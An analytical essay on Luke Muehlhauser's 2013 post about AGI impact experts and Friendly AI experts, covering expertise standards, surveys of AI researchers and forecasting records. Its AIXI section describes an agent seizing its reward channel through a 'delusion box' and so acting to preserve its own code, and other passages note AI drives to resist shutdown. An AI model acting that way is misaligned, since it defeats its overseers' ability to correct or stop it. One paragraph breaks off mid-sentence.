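# Muehlhauser's "AGI Impact Experts and Friendly AI Experts" and the question of whom to trust on AI risk

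## The 2013 post and its two kinds of expert

In the spring of 2013 Luke Muehlhauser published a blog post on what it would take to be an expert on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. He was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of building AGI. Nobody had built AGI, so nobody had a record of predicting its effects correctly or designing it safely, and it was unclear whether the usual marks of an expert, such as a professorship or the respect of colleagues, were good evidence of expertise on AGI.

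In MIRI's post *AGI Impact Experts and Friendly AI Experts*, Muehlhauser separates skill at forecasting how AGI will affect the world from skill at designing AGI that people can trust. He lists what a person with either skill should be able to do, in order to describe the people MIRI hoped to find and train. The list is also a fair guide to whose judgement to rely on for readers who cannot check the arguments about AI risk themselves. Muehlhauser barely discusses this use, and applies it only once, when he dismisses the AGI forecasts of a panel of leading AI researchers because its members did not know the existing arguments.

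### MIRI in early 2013

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the organisation in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. For years it devoted much of its effort to public outreach, above all through an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Singularity University acquired the conference in December 2012. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations, and MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January.

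In a strategy update of 13 April, MIRI (2013) sorted its past research into expository work (writing up known ideas clearly), strategic work (studying how technologies will develop and which actions available today would help) and Friendly AI research. "Friendly AI" was MIRI's term for AGI designed so that it can be trusted to act well towards people. The institute would now cut back on outreach, because Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had recently stepped up its own, a centre at Cambridge was beginning to do the same, and both had more prestige than MIRI. It would put most of its research money into the mathematical side of Friendly AI. Good strategic research was hard to commission, since very few people knew enough to do it and most of the existing analysis had been shared only in private conversation. A mathematician, by contrast, can work on a clearly stated problem without holding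 any view on AI risk. MIRI's favourite example was Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, who had commented on a draft of its first mathematical result within hours of its going online.

The post came out a few weeks later. Muehlhauser's April newsletter celebrates the relaunch but does not mention the post. *MIRI May Newsletter* announces it as an account of "the two types of experts MIRI hopes to cultivate," and Muehlhauser's blog archive lists it between an item of 29 April and two of 15 May. In the post's last paragraph, Muehlhauser writes that MIRI and the two university centres are short of people as well as money, and that he hopes to "light the path" for readers who might want to contribute.

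### The two definitions

An AGI impact expert, in Muehlhauser's sense, is good at predicting how AI will develop and what AGI would do to society, and at identifying the actions most likely to help humanity come through safely. His examples of predicting AI development are building computational models of AI progress and reasoning about "intelligence explosion microeconomics." That phrase comes from a long report that Yudkowsky had just finished. In it, he asks how much a machine gains each time it uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, and whether the process then accelerates or dies out.

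A Friendly AI expert is good at the mathematics of making AGI trustworthy. Muehlhauser's examples are the work done at MIRI's research workshops and a few papers, including one by Paul Christiano and colleagues that came out of the first workshop. He says MIRI chose the odd word "Friendly" partly to avoid sounding knowledgeable. "Ethical AI" might sound like a subject one could look up in an encyclopedia, and he thought nobody understood trustworthy AI nearly well enough for that.

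The two definitions closely match the strategic research and Friendly AI research described in the April update, so the post partly describes the people MIRI had just found so scarce. But the two kinds of expertise overlap more than the headings suggest. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), recorded that October, Muehlhauser says he moved to technical work partly because he expected certain strategic insights to come only from doing Friendly AI research. If he was right, a good impact expert needs at least some of a Friendly AI expert's training.

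### Ericsson's standard

Muehlhauser takes his idea of expertise from the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson, who studied how people become exceptionally good at things. In some fields, such as philosophy, people count as experts because their peers regard them as experts. Ericsson objects that peer recognition does not guarantee ability. He says recognised experts sometimes do no better than novices at selecting stocks, treating psychotherapy patients and making forecasts, even though these tasks are central to their jobs.

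Ericsson's alternative is "reliably superior performance on representative tasks", meaning consistently doing better than other people on tasks typical of the field, whatever one's reputation. Chess is the model case. To test whether chess ratings measure anything beyond standing among players, researchers show players a position from a game and ask for the best move. The task is suitable because choosing good moves is most of playing chess, every player can be given the same positions, and some answers are better than others. Players' ratings correlate strongly with the quality of the moves they choose. Muehlhauser adds that similar methods have confirmed expertise in medicine, sport, Scrabble and music.

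Muehlhauser wants a similar test for AGI expertise. He writes that impact experts who endorse one another but predict no better than laypeople "won't do humanity much good", and neither will Friendly AI experts who cannot produce relevant mathematics. This standard is demanding. The chess test works because someone can set the task and mark it on the same day, and every test he goes on to propose can be judged by how close it comes to that.

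### What a Friendly AI expert should be able to do

Both kinds of expert should know the existing arguments in their subject and be unusually sensitive to evidence. Muehlhauser reasons that science usually copes with human bias by accumulating evidence until nobody can ignore it. That isn't possible for technologies that do not exist yet, so the people thinking about them have to draw more accurate conclusions from less evidence. He suspects that this skill can be trained and that hardly anyone has tried. The best musicians practise four hours a day for years, and Bobby Fischer reportedly practised chess for fourteen hours a day during one period, but Muehlhauser thinks hardly anyone spends even four hours a day practising good reasoning. This is a reasonable case for training, but it does not provide a test of expertise, because hours of practice do not measure how well someone reasons.

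He names further abilities for the Friendly AI expert in particular, starting with producing new mathematical results. This is his strongest criterion, because other mathematicians can check a proof. The result that had attracted Gowers is an example of what he had in mind. An AI that rewrites itself should be able to trust its successor's reasoning. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, makes this difficult. It says roughly that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so an AI using such a system cannot simply prove that a successor with the same reasoning is reliable. Four people spent a week in November 2012 on the problem and found a logic that assigns probabilities to statements. This logic avoids a related theorem of Alfred Tarski's, which shows that ordinary formal languages cannot define their own truth. The result was partial,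 and Muehlhauser fairly described it as something that "may lead to a solution".

He also asks for the ability to turn a vague philosophical concept into a formal one. Claude Shannon did this for information, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern for rational choice, and Andrey Kolmogorov for complexity, which he equated with the length of the shortest program that outputs the object. A less famous example is Moshe Tennenholtz's "program equilibrium". Philosophers had long wondered whether two rational players could cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by betraying the other. Tennenholtz replaced the players with programs that can read each other's code, and showed that some such programs cooperate. MIRI hoped that every philosophical problem in Friendly AI, including what human values would become on reflection, would eventually be formalised too.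 Muehlhauser concedes that the skill has no standard measure. His examples are all successes that people recognised afterwards, so they show that such work is possible but not how to identify someone who is about to do it.

The remaining ability is the most distinctive. Muehlhauser borrows Yudkowsky's description of it as "seeing the correspondence of mathematical structures to What Happens in the Real World." The expert reads the formal specification of an AI and notices how the AI would behave if built. The expert also has to fix the problems they notice. In Yudkowsky's example from decision theory, the study of rules for choosing, someone sees that an agent following a certain rule would be open to blackmail and then writes down a rule that is less vulnerable. The post's main example is AIXI.

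### The AIXI example

AIXI is computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. No computer can run it, because its equations are incomputable. Theorists use it to study the limit of what computable agents could do.

In the definition, the agent and its environment take turns. The agent outputs an action, and the environment returns an observation that includes a reward between 0 and 1. The agent starts with no information about which environment it is in, so it considers every computer program that would have returned the observations so far in response to its actions so far. It gives a program of length *n* bits the weight 2^−*n*. A program ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much, so the agent favors simple explanations. The agent uses these weights to calculate, for each possible action, the total reward it can expect over a fixed number of future steps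 if it also chooses well at every later step. It takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose a programmer rewards the agent from a keyboard, typing 1 after useful work and 0 otherwise. The equations refer only to the number that arrives, not to the useful work or the programmer's approval that it is supposed to represent. The agent can make 1s arrive by working or by taking control of the keyboard. Once it has learned enough about the world to consider taking control, that option scores at least as well as working, because nobody can then type a 0. This is what Yudkowsky meant by saying that AIXI "will try to gain control of its reward channel." Dixon-Luinenburg (2020) traces his argument to an old mailing-list message. As Muehlhauser says, Yudkowsky had not written down a technical demonstration.

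Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau supplied one in 2011, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They worked at research institutes in Switzerland and France, and Muehlhauser describes their work as independent. They add a "delusion box" to the environment. This device sits between the world and the agent's inputs and runs whatever program the agent gives it. At first the box passes observations through unchanged, but the agent could program it to report a reward of 1 at every step.

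Let *P* be the probability that the agent assigns to there being such a box, and *r* the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than *P*, even if the case without a box counts for nothing. Leaving it alone is worth less than *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*), even if the agent gets full reward in the case without a box. Using the box is therefore the better option once *P* is greater than 1/(2 − *r*). If the average reward for honest work is 0.5, the agent switches by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If it is 0.9, the agent switches by the time it is about 91% sure. A higher reward for honest work delays the switch, but as long as that reward is below the maximum, the agent will switch once it is sure enough.

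Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares this to a 1954 experiment in which a rat pressed a bar that sent current into the reward centre of its own brain. Ring and Orseau's later steps suggest that the result is less harmless than this comparison can make it sound. They let the environment overwrite the agent's program, and consider a simple case in which the only possible replacement sets the reward to 0. The reward then stays at 1 exactly as long as the original program is in place, so an optimal reward maximiser behaves just like an agent whose sole task is to preserve its own code.

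Yudkowsky also remarked that AIXI "may drop an anvil on its own head." AIXI sends actions into the environment and receives observations from it, but its equations place the computation that chooses the actions outside the environment, much as Descartes placed the mind outside the physical world. Every program that AIXI considers as a description of the world takes in AIXI's next action and returns another observation. None of them can represent an anvil landing on the computer and no further action being chosen. So although the equations give AIXI no reason to want to be crushed, AIXI can't count being crushed as the end of its rewards.

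Ring and Orseau call this assumption unrealistic and relax it in stages. In a companion paper they let the environment read the agent's code and let the agent modify itself. The agent can then die, meaning that it changes its code and no longer pursues its goal. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* the environment can rewrite the code too, so it can also cause the agent's death. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) deals with memory. AIXI's memory is perfect, but a real machine's memory is a physical object that the world can alter. Part of the boundary remains, since in the model with rewritable code an infinitely fast computer outside the environment still executes whatever code it finds there.

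Ring and Orseau call most of their results "statements" backed by "arguments", and reserve "theorem" and "proof" for something stricter. They also stipulate the delusion box and assume that the agent has explored enough to be nearly certain of it. They establish that an agent of this type will control its reward signal if it can and has the evidence that it can, but not whether a given machine would ever get that far. This conditional result has held up well. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), a paper by Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter himself on how to avoid the problem, cites Ring and Orseau for AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking."

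### The trouble with measuring it

Muehlhauser admits that the skill shown in the AIXI example "may be difficult to measure objectively." He answers that the same is true of much of what universities, hedge funds and technology companies look for in mathematicians, and that they still do well at finding talented people.

This sits badly with the standard he set a few paragraphs earlier. A recruiter's opinion of a candidate is a judgement of reputation and promise, which is close to the peer recognition that Ericsson had found wanting, and Muehlhauser gives no evidence that recruiters are as good as he says. Hedge funds are an unlucky choice of example, given that selecting stocks was on Ericsson's list of tasks at which recognised experts can fail. One could reply that recruiters learn from their mistakes, because the new professor does or does not prove theorems and the new trader does or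 does not make money. That seems right to me as a defence of recruiters in general, but it

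## Checking whether someone knows the arguments

At a minimum, Muehlhauser expects both kinds of expert to know the existing arguments. He calls this scholastic expertise, which means knowing a subject's main debates, the usual arguments and counterarguments, and who makes them. An outsider can check this more easily than anything else on his list, since a conversation or a few pages of someone's writing will often be enough. His example is Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher, who by 2013 had worked on the effects of AGI on and off for more than a decade.

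Muehlhauser writes in MIRI's post that most AI researchers lack scholastic expertise in AGI's impact, but he doesn't blame them: "That's not their job." Someone whose job is to make a speech recogniser more accurate has no professional reason to read about what would happen after AGI. He finds it "hard to see much value" in the AGI predictions of the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures because, he says, none of its members had known scholastic expertise in the subject and only one, Alan Mackworth, was even "barely" involved in machine ethics. He makes this harsh judgment of a group of leading scientists in one sentence.

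### The panel of 2008–2009

The president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened the panel in 2008. AAAI lists 25 eminent researchers as members, among them Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun, with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell as co-chairs. They split into three groups, one of which dealt with the pace of progress and the loss of human control. After several months of discussion by email and telephone, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The co-chairs chose the site partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA.

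The organisers knew where the worry about control came from. In the panel's brief, they cite the statistician I. J. Good, who coined the term "intelligence explosion" for the runaway self-improvement that Yudkowsky later analysed. They also promise a review of such concerns and a response to them.

Horvitz and Selman (2009) write in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, that the participants reviewed earlier writings on the intelligence explosion and doubted that one would happen or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The group proposed telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning attention to shorter-term problems, such as privacy and criminal uses of AI. But they agreed that more research on understanding and verifying what complex computer systems might do would be valuable, to reduce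 surprises. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely its different versions are.

Muehlhauser's dismissal is partly unfair. He judges the members by what they were known for, but people can learn the arguments without publishing on them, and the members had at least read some of the literature. He also does not mention the research they asked for, some of which is close to what MIRI wanted.

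A better reason to give the panel's forecast little weight is that the interim report contains almost no reasoning. Horvitz and Selman want scientists to share "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm" but do not say what the rationale is. The members may have thought that machines could not improve themselves, that each improvement would be harder than the last, or that people would stay in control throughout. Without knowing which, a reader cannot tell whether the panel had an answer to Good's argument or only found the idea far-fetched. The nearest thing to a reason is a remark that AI scientists themselves found the field's progress somewhat disappointing, which is a reason to expect AGI late but has no bearing on what AGI would do.

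A short interim summary can't be expected to give a full argument, but the final report had still not appeared three years later, when a book on the singularity reprinted the summary as Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2012). In a reply printed with it, the machine learning researcher Itamar Arel attributed the panel's attitude to frustration at the lack of a breakthrough. He wrote that a breakthrough might come soon and that dismissing these scenarios could prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions."

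### How the co-chair's view of the risk changed

According to Selman's *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, the general feeling in 2009 was that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. Warnings came from outside the field, and the panel found them alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently. Selman gives several reasons, above all that machine perception had finally begun to work after more than fifty years of trying. Neural networks had improved enormously with more data and computing power. Researchers had not predicted this, and many had given up on neural networks.

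Selman was AAAI's president by the time of the Future of Life Institute's interview *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In it, he recalls the panel's consensus that it was "almost too early to worry". He still thinks that was right at the time, when AI was largely an academic subject. But he now considers an existential threat from AI real, though he is unsure how near it is. He also says that most AI researchers accept safety as a legitimate topic. He credits the change partly to the scientists Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who pressed the concern on their colleagues, and partly to AI systems starting to work.

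This account supports Muehlhauser's low opinion of the panel's forecast more than it supports his explanation that the members didn't know the arguments. If that had been the problem, one would expect Selman to say that they later read the arguments and were persuaded. He suggests this to some extent when he credits Russell and Tegmark, but he mostly describes people who misjudged how fast their own field would move, a subject on which they were as well informed as anybody. He also remarks that the warnings came from outside AI. The panel seems to have discounted them partly because of who gave them, much as Muehlhauser discounts the panel's view.

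AAAI (2025), a second panel report, shows a better acquaintance with the arguments. Seven members of the old panel, including both co-chairs and Mackworth, sat on the new one, as did Russell. The chapter on ethics and safety lays out the case for concern step by step. People find it hard to specify objectives correctly, so AI systems will probably end up pursuing objectives that differ from ours. Almost any objective gives a system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, and people may be unable to stop a system more capable than they are. Readers can disagree with any of these steps, which they couldn't do with the 2009 summary.

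The chapter also explains how the gap Muehlhauser noticed came about. AI had been through several "winters", when funders and other computer scientists lost patience with the field's broken promises. AI researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future, and philosophers such as Bostrom took over. So Muehlhauser was right that these questions had not been AI researchers' job, but that was partly the researchers' own choice.

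### Field's survey

A panel of 25 is a small sample, and in 2013 Muehlhauser had no figures on what AI researchers in general knew. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) provides some. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About 10% replied, and a few others brought the total to 111 respondents. Two-thirds were academics and about a sixth worked in industry. Ten were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme where Field did the study.

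Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The table gives the share who had never heard of each term or had heard only its name. It leaves out "machine learning algorithms", which everybody knew.

| Term | Rough meaning | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 30% |
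| Scalable oversight | Keeping control of AI systems that become more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | Agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |
| Logistic regression | A standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes | 2% | 0% |
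| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on the available data | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | A way of mapping how many uncertain quantities depend on one another | 41% | 44% |

Instrumental convergence matters most here, because much of the case for concern depends on it. A machine meant to cure a disease and one meant to win at chess both do better if nobody switches them off, so both have a reason to resist being switched off, although nobody gave them that goal. In the abstract, Field writes that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" the concept, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or better. Another 16% or so knew a little about it, and 63% had at most heard the name.

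This is decent evidence for Muehlhauser's claim that AI researchers tend not to know the debate. The true figures may be worse, because people with an interest in AI safety were probably more willing to answer a survey about it, and Field deliberately added a group of safety researchers. But recognising a term is a crude measure of knowing an argument. About half of the respondents agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, so some must have accepted the idea without knowing its name. Two in five had at most heard of Markov random fields, a textbook topic in their own field, yet nobody would disregard their views on machine learning for that reason.

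The survey also covers only half of what Muehlhauser means by scholastic expertise, because it doesn't test knowledge of the counterarguments. All four safety terms come from writing by people who take the risk seriously, so a respondent could know them well without being able to state one good objection. The objections are also harder to look up. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) finds that academic work has rarely treated sceptical arguments rigorously, and reconstructs three of them, including the complaint that talk of extinction is a distraction. Worried experts may therefore know the safety terms but only a weak version of the case against their view.

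### Does ignorance explain the scepticism?

Field goes further than Muehlhauser and suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The evidence is correlational. Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI (−0.30), that catastrophic risks are overstated (−0.23) and that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own (−0.19). The pattern was similar for scalable oversight. Of those who knew the term at least fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

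These correlations are weak, although Field calls them strong in the conclusion. A correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. In Field's appendix, a correlation of 0.22 only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the weakest of these could be due to chance. Most respondents (77%) thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and familiarity had almost no connection with whether they thought so.

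A bigger difficulty is that worry about AI may lead people to learn the arguments, rather than the reverse. People who are already worried have more reason to read the safety literature than people who found the worry silly when they first heard it. A survey would then find that the worried know more even if reading had never changed anyone's mind. Temperament could also produce this pattern. Field borrows a distinction from the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt between an engineering approach, which starts from the problems of existing systems, and a philosophical one, which involves reasoning about the limits of very advanced systems. People who enjoy the philosophical approach may both read more about instrumental convergence and find it more convincing.

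The safety researchers, for their part, knew less than the others about the harder machine learning topics, such as Markov random fields. Across the whole sample, people who knew that topic better were more likely to say that AGI is too far away to worry about (0.28), a link about as strong as the ones Field relies on. If not knowing about instrumental convergence discredits the sceptics, then not knowing machine learning should count equally against people who are worried. Neither inference seems safe. The comparison between groups is also fragile, because only seven of the ten safety researchers seem to have answered the questions about their beliefs. Every average that Field reports for those answers is a whole number of sevenths.

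Field also ran a small experiment, which can give better evidence than a correlation. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and rated the same nine statements before and after. Three passages warned of dangers from advanced technology, including an excerpt by Russell on alignment. The fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to show that the readings had any effect. If sceptics only lacked information, one would hope for a larger shift, though a reading of under five minutes covers very little of the literature.

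Longer exposure to the arguments had more effect on a different audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk before and after about an hour of argument and discussion. Among the 89 who answered both times, the average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to 57%. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. So exposure to the arguments can cause concern, at least in the short term. But the speaker was Nate Soares, MIRI's president and a co-author of the survey, and people who had chosen to hear a talk on extinction may be easier to persuade than a sceptical researcher.

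The first round of answers at Harvard is harder to reconcile with Field's suggestion, because people who already knew a lot about the subject were no more worried than those who knew little. But everyone there had chosen to come, so this can't settle how knowledge and worry are related among AI researchers. Among them, the link seems to exist but is modest. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a much larger survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave extinction a median chance of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little. The selection objection applies to that difference too. A fairer experiment would give randomly chosen researchers a weeks-long course that includes the best objections, and ask for their views again a year later.

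### What knowing the arguments is worth

Until someone runs that experiment, it is reasonable to give less weight to an opinion when the person lacks scholastic expertise, but not to conclude that the opposite is true. Suppose a researcher says that AI is harmless because we can always turn it off, and has never heard the reply that a system with almost any goal has a reason to prevent this. The researcher's confidence is then little evidence that AI is harmless, because the researcher has not considered the main objection, but the conclusion could still be true. Another researcher might know the reply and explain why it fails for the systems that companies are likely to build, and that opinion deserves consideration. Confidence that AGI will kill everyone should also be discounted if the person cannot give the best reasons for doubting it.

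Muehlhauser acknowledges that passing the test might not mean much either. Experts in everything "from Zoroastrian theology to theoretical time travel" have scholastic expertise, he writes. A scholar of Zoroastrianism can explain what its theologians disagreed about and why, but that knowledge gives the scholar no special ability to find out whether its god exists. He accepts that the same could be true of AGI, and that perhaps "we shouldn't place any value" on the opinions of people who know the debate, since they may be no better than others at anything more practical. Even for Bostrom, Muehlhauser's own example, knowing the arguments well shows that he has considered the objections, but not that his predictions are any good.

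## Checking whether someone can forecast

Muehlhauser says an AGI impact expert should be able to forecast technological progress, especially in AI, reliably better than other people. He admits that nobody has found a reliable way to forecast technology over the long term. Forecasters seem to need regular feedback to become good, and someone who predicts what AGI will have done by 2050 has to wait until then to find out whether they were right. So in his MIRI post he relies instead on habits that should improve forecasts and that an outsider can look for today.

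One forecasting skill is adjusting an estimate by the right amount in response to modest evidence. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, which is odds of 1 to 4. A new system then passes a test, and this result is twice as likely if AGI is that close as if it isn't. The odds should double to 1 to 2, or about 33%. People can easily leave the estimate unchanged or jump to near certainty instead. A reader can check whether somebody's published estimates have moved by sensible amounts over the years, though this takes some judgement about how strong each piece of evidence was.

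Muehlhauser takes three more habits from Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock, who had studied and trained forecasters. They want numerical probabilities, because no event can contradict "AGI may come soon", while a long list of statements like "30% by 2030" can be scored. They want scenarios to include signposts, which are observable events that would show whether the world was moving towards or away from the scenario. They also advise forecasters to compare their numbers with a group average, which is often more accurate than most of the group's members. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, also suggest splitting a question into parts, since some may resolve early enough to give feedback. For example, a forecast of AGI might separate the price of computing power, which anyone can check every year, from the quality of algorithms.

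A person could do all of this and still forecast badly. The habits mostly make it possible to find out.

### Grind and insight

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress that comes from "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, from progress that needs "insight", meaning new and unexpected ideas. People predict grind fairly well. Video games, for example, come out late, but seldom absurdly late. Their example of insight is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove such a conjecture. Many forecasters treat AGI as pure grind, because they assume it will arrive once computers match some property of the brain. Armstrong and Sotala complain that these forecasters often don't show that AGI needs no new ideas. Muehlhauser thought AI looked like an insight technology.

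On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it a day later.

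Forecasters had mostly expected something like this to take longer. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median of 339 experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or help substantially, by 2040. Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the announcement forecasters still expected the proof in 2035. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median answer to *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, but only 17 people had answered. That question also requires an AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof, so Alpöge's announcement doesn't settle it.

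This fits Armstrong and Sotala's view that insight is hard to time, but it also makes their distinction between insight and grind less useful. If companies can get mathematical insight by spending more on training and running models, then insight has become partly a matter of grind, and forecasts based on spending may do better than they expected.

### The record up to 2012

Armstrong and Sotala's main evidence is a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates often differed by fifty years. About a third of the expert predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. Predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala conclude that the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from the non-experts', and Muehlhauser cites their paper in 2013 for the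 claim that both groups are particularly bad at predicting AI.

The comparison rested on a spreadsheet error. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts noted that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person had arrived at a date, in which one of the categories was "expert authority". Several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, therefore counted as experts in one entry and non-experts in another. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

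Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% expected it in 10 to 25 years and 8% in more than 75. For other AI researchers the figures were 27% and 23%, and for people who were neither researchers nor futurists they were 13% and 50%. This doesn't tell us which group was more accurate, because most of the predicted dates had not arrived. But the experts still disagree widely after the correction, and most of them must be wrong if their dates are fifty years apart.

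Muehlhauser (2016), writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, checked the original sources and found the history of AI forecasting less embarrassing than its reputation. Hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but later writers often exaggerate it. For example, they often repeat a 1970 *Life* magazine quote in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contains plain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50. AGI had not arrived by 2022, so the largest group was right.

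Muehlhauser also found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in one collection came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and a single series of interviews. People who talk to each other tend to make the same mistakes, so the collection holds less independent evidence than its size suggests.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

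A tournament gives better evidence than a collection of old quotations, because the organisers fix the questions before anyone knows the answers. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs the expert panel mentioned above, asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, usually about geopolitics. The others were domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of a subject such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. Participants earned rewards for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved others' forecasts.

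By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate overall, and both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, as Horowitz and Tetlock would have expected, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The institute notes that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which favors such rules.

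Both groups expected too little of AI. The table shows the probability that each gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
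| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Domain experts may simply expect fast progress in the fields they study, so their more accurate AI forecasts don't necessarily show that they understood AI better. They also expected faster change than superforecasters did in climate technology, and that made them less accurate there. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from domain experts.

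### What one question can show

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. This result favours the domain experts by a likelihood ratio of about 3.7 (8.6 divided by 2.3). Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to have the better picture of AI progress should now be about 79% confident that the domain experts had it.

By squared error, however, both groups did very badly, and the difference between them is small. This score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as possible. The domain experts score (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84, and the superforecasters (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95. Anyone who had answered "50%" without thinking would have scored 0.25.

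The result of one question is weak evidence for or against a forecaster. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 2.3% to many events will see about one in 43 of them happen. If AI had missed the gold medal, the result would have favoured the superforecasters, but only by 0.977 to 0.914, or 1.07 to 1. It would take about twenty such results to cancel out the one surprise, so a comparison based on a few questions depends heavily on whether they include a surprise.

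The other AI questions add less evidence than they would if all four were independent. All four depended on how quickly AI models improved, and a forecaster who misjudged that would probably have been wrong on every one. Multiplying their ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the domain experts, which therefore overstates the evidence.

### Are short-range questions the right test?

Ericsson's standard is that a good test uses tasks typical of the field, and predicting a benchmark score three years ahead is only part of an impact expert's job. The tournament's resolved AI questions test whether someone can forecast the speed of progress, but not whether they can forecast AGI's effects on society or which actions would help.

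*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* finds that participants agreed much more about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk. If a worried expert and a sceptic expect much the same in 2025, we can't tell from the events of 2025 which of them is right about 2100.

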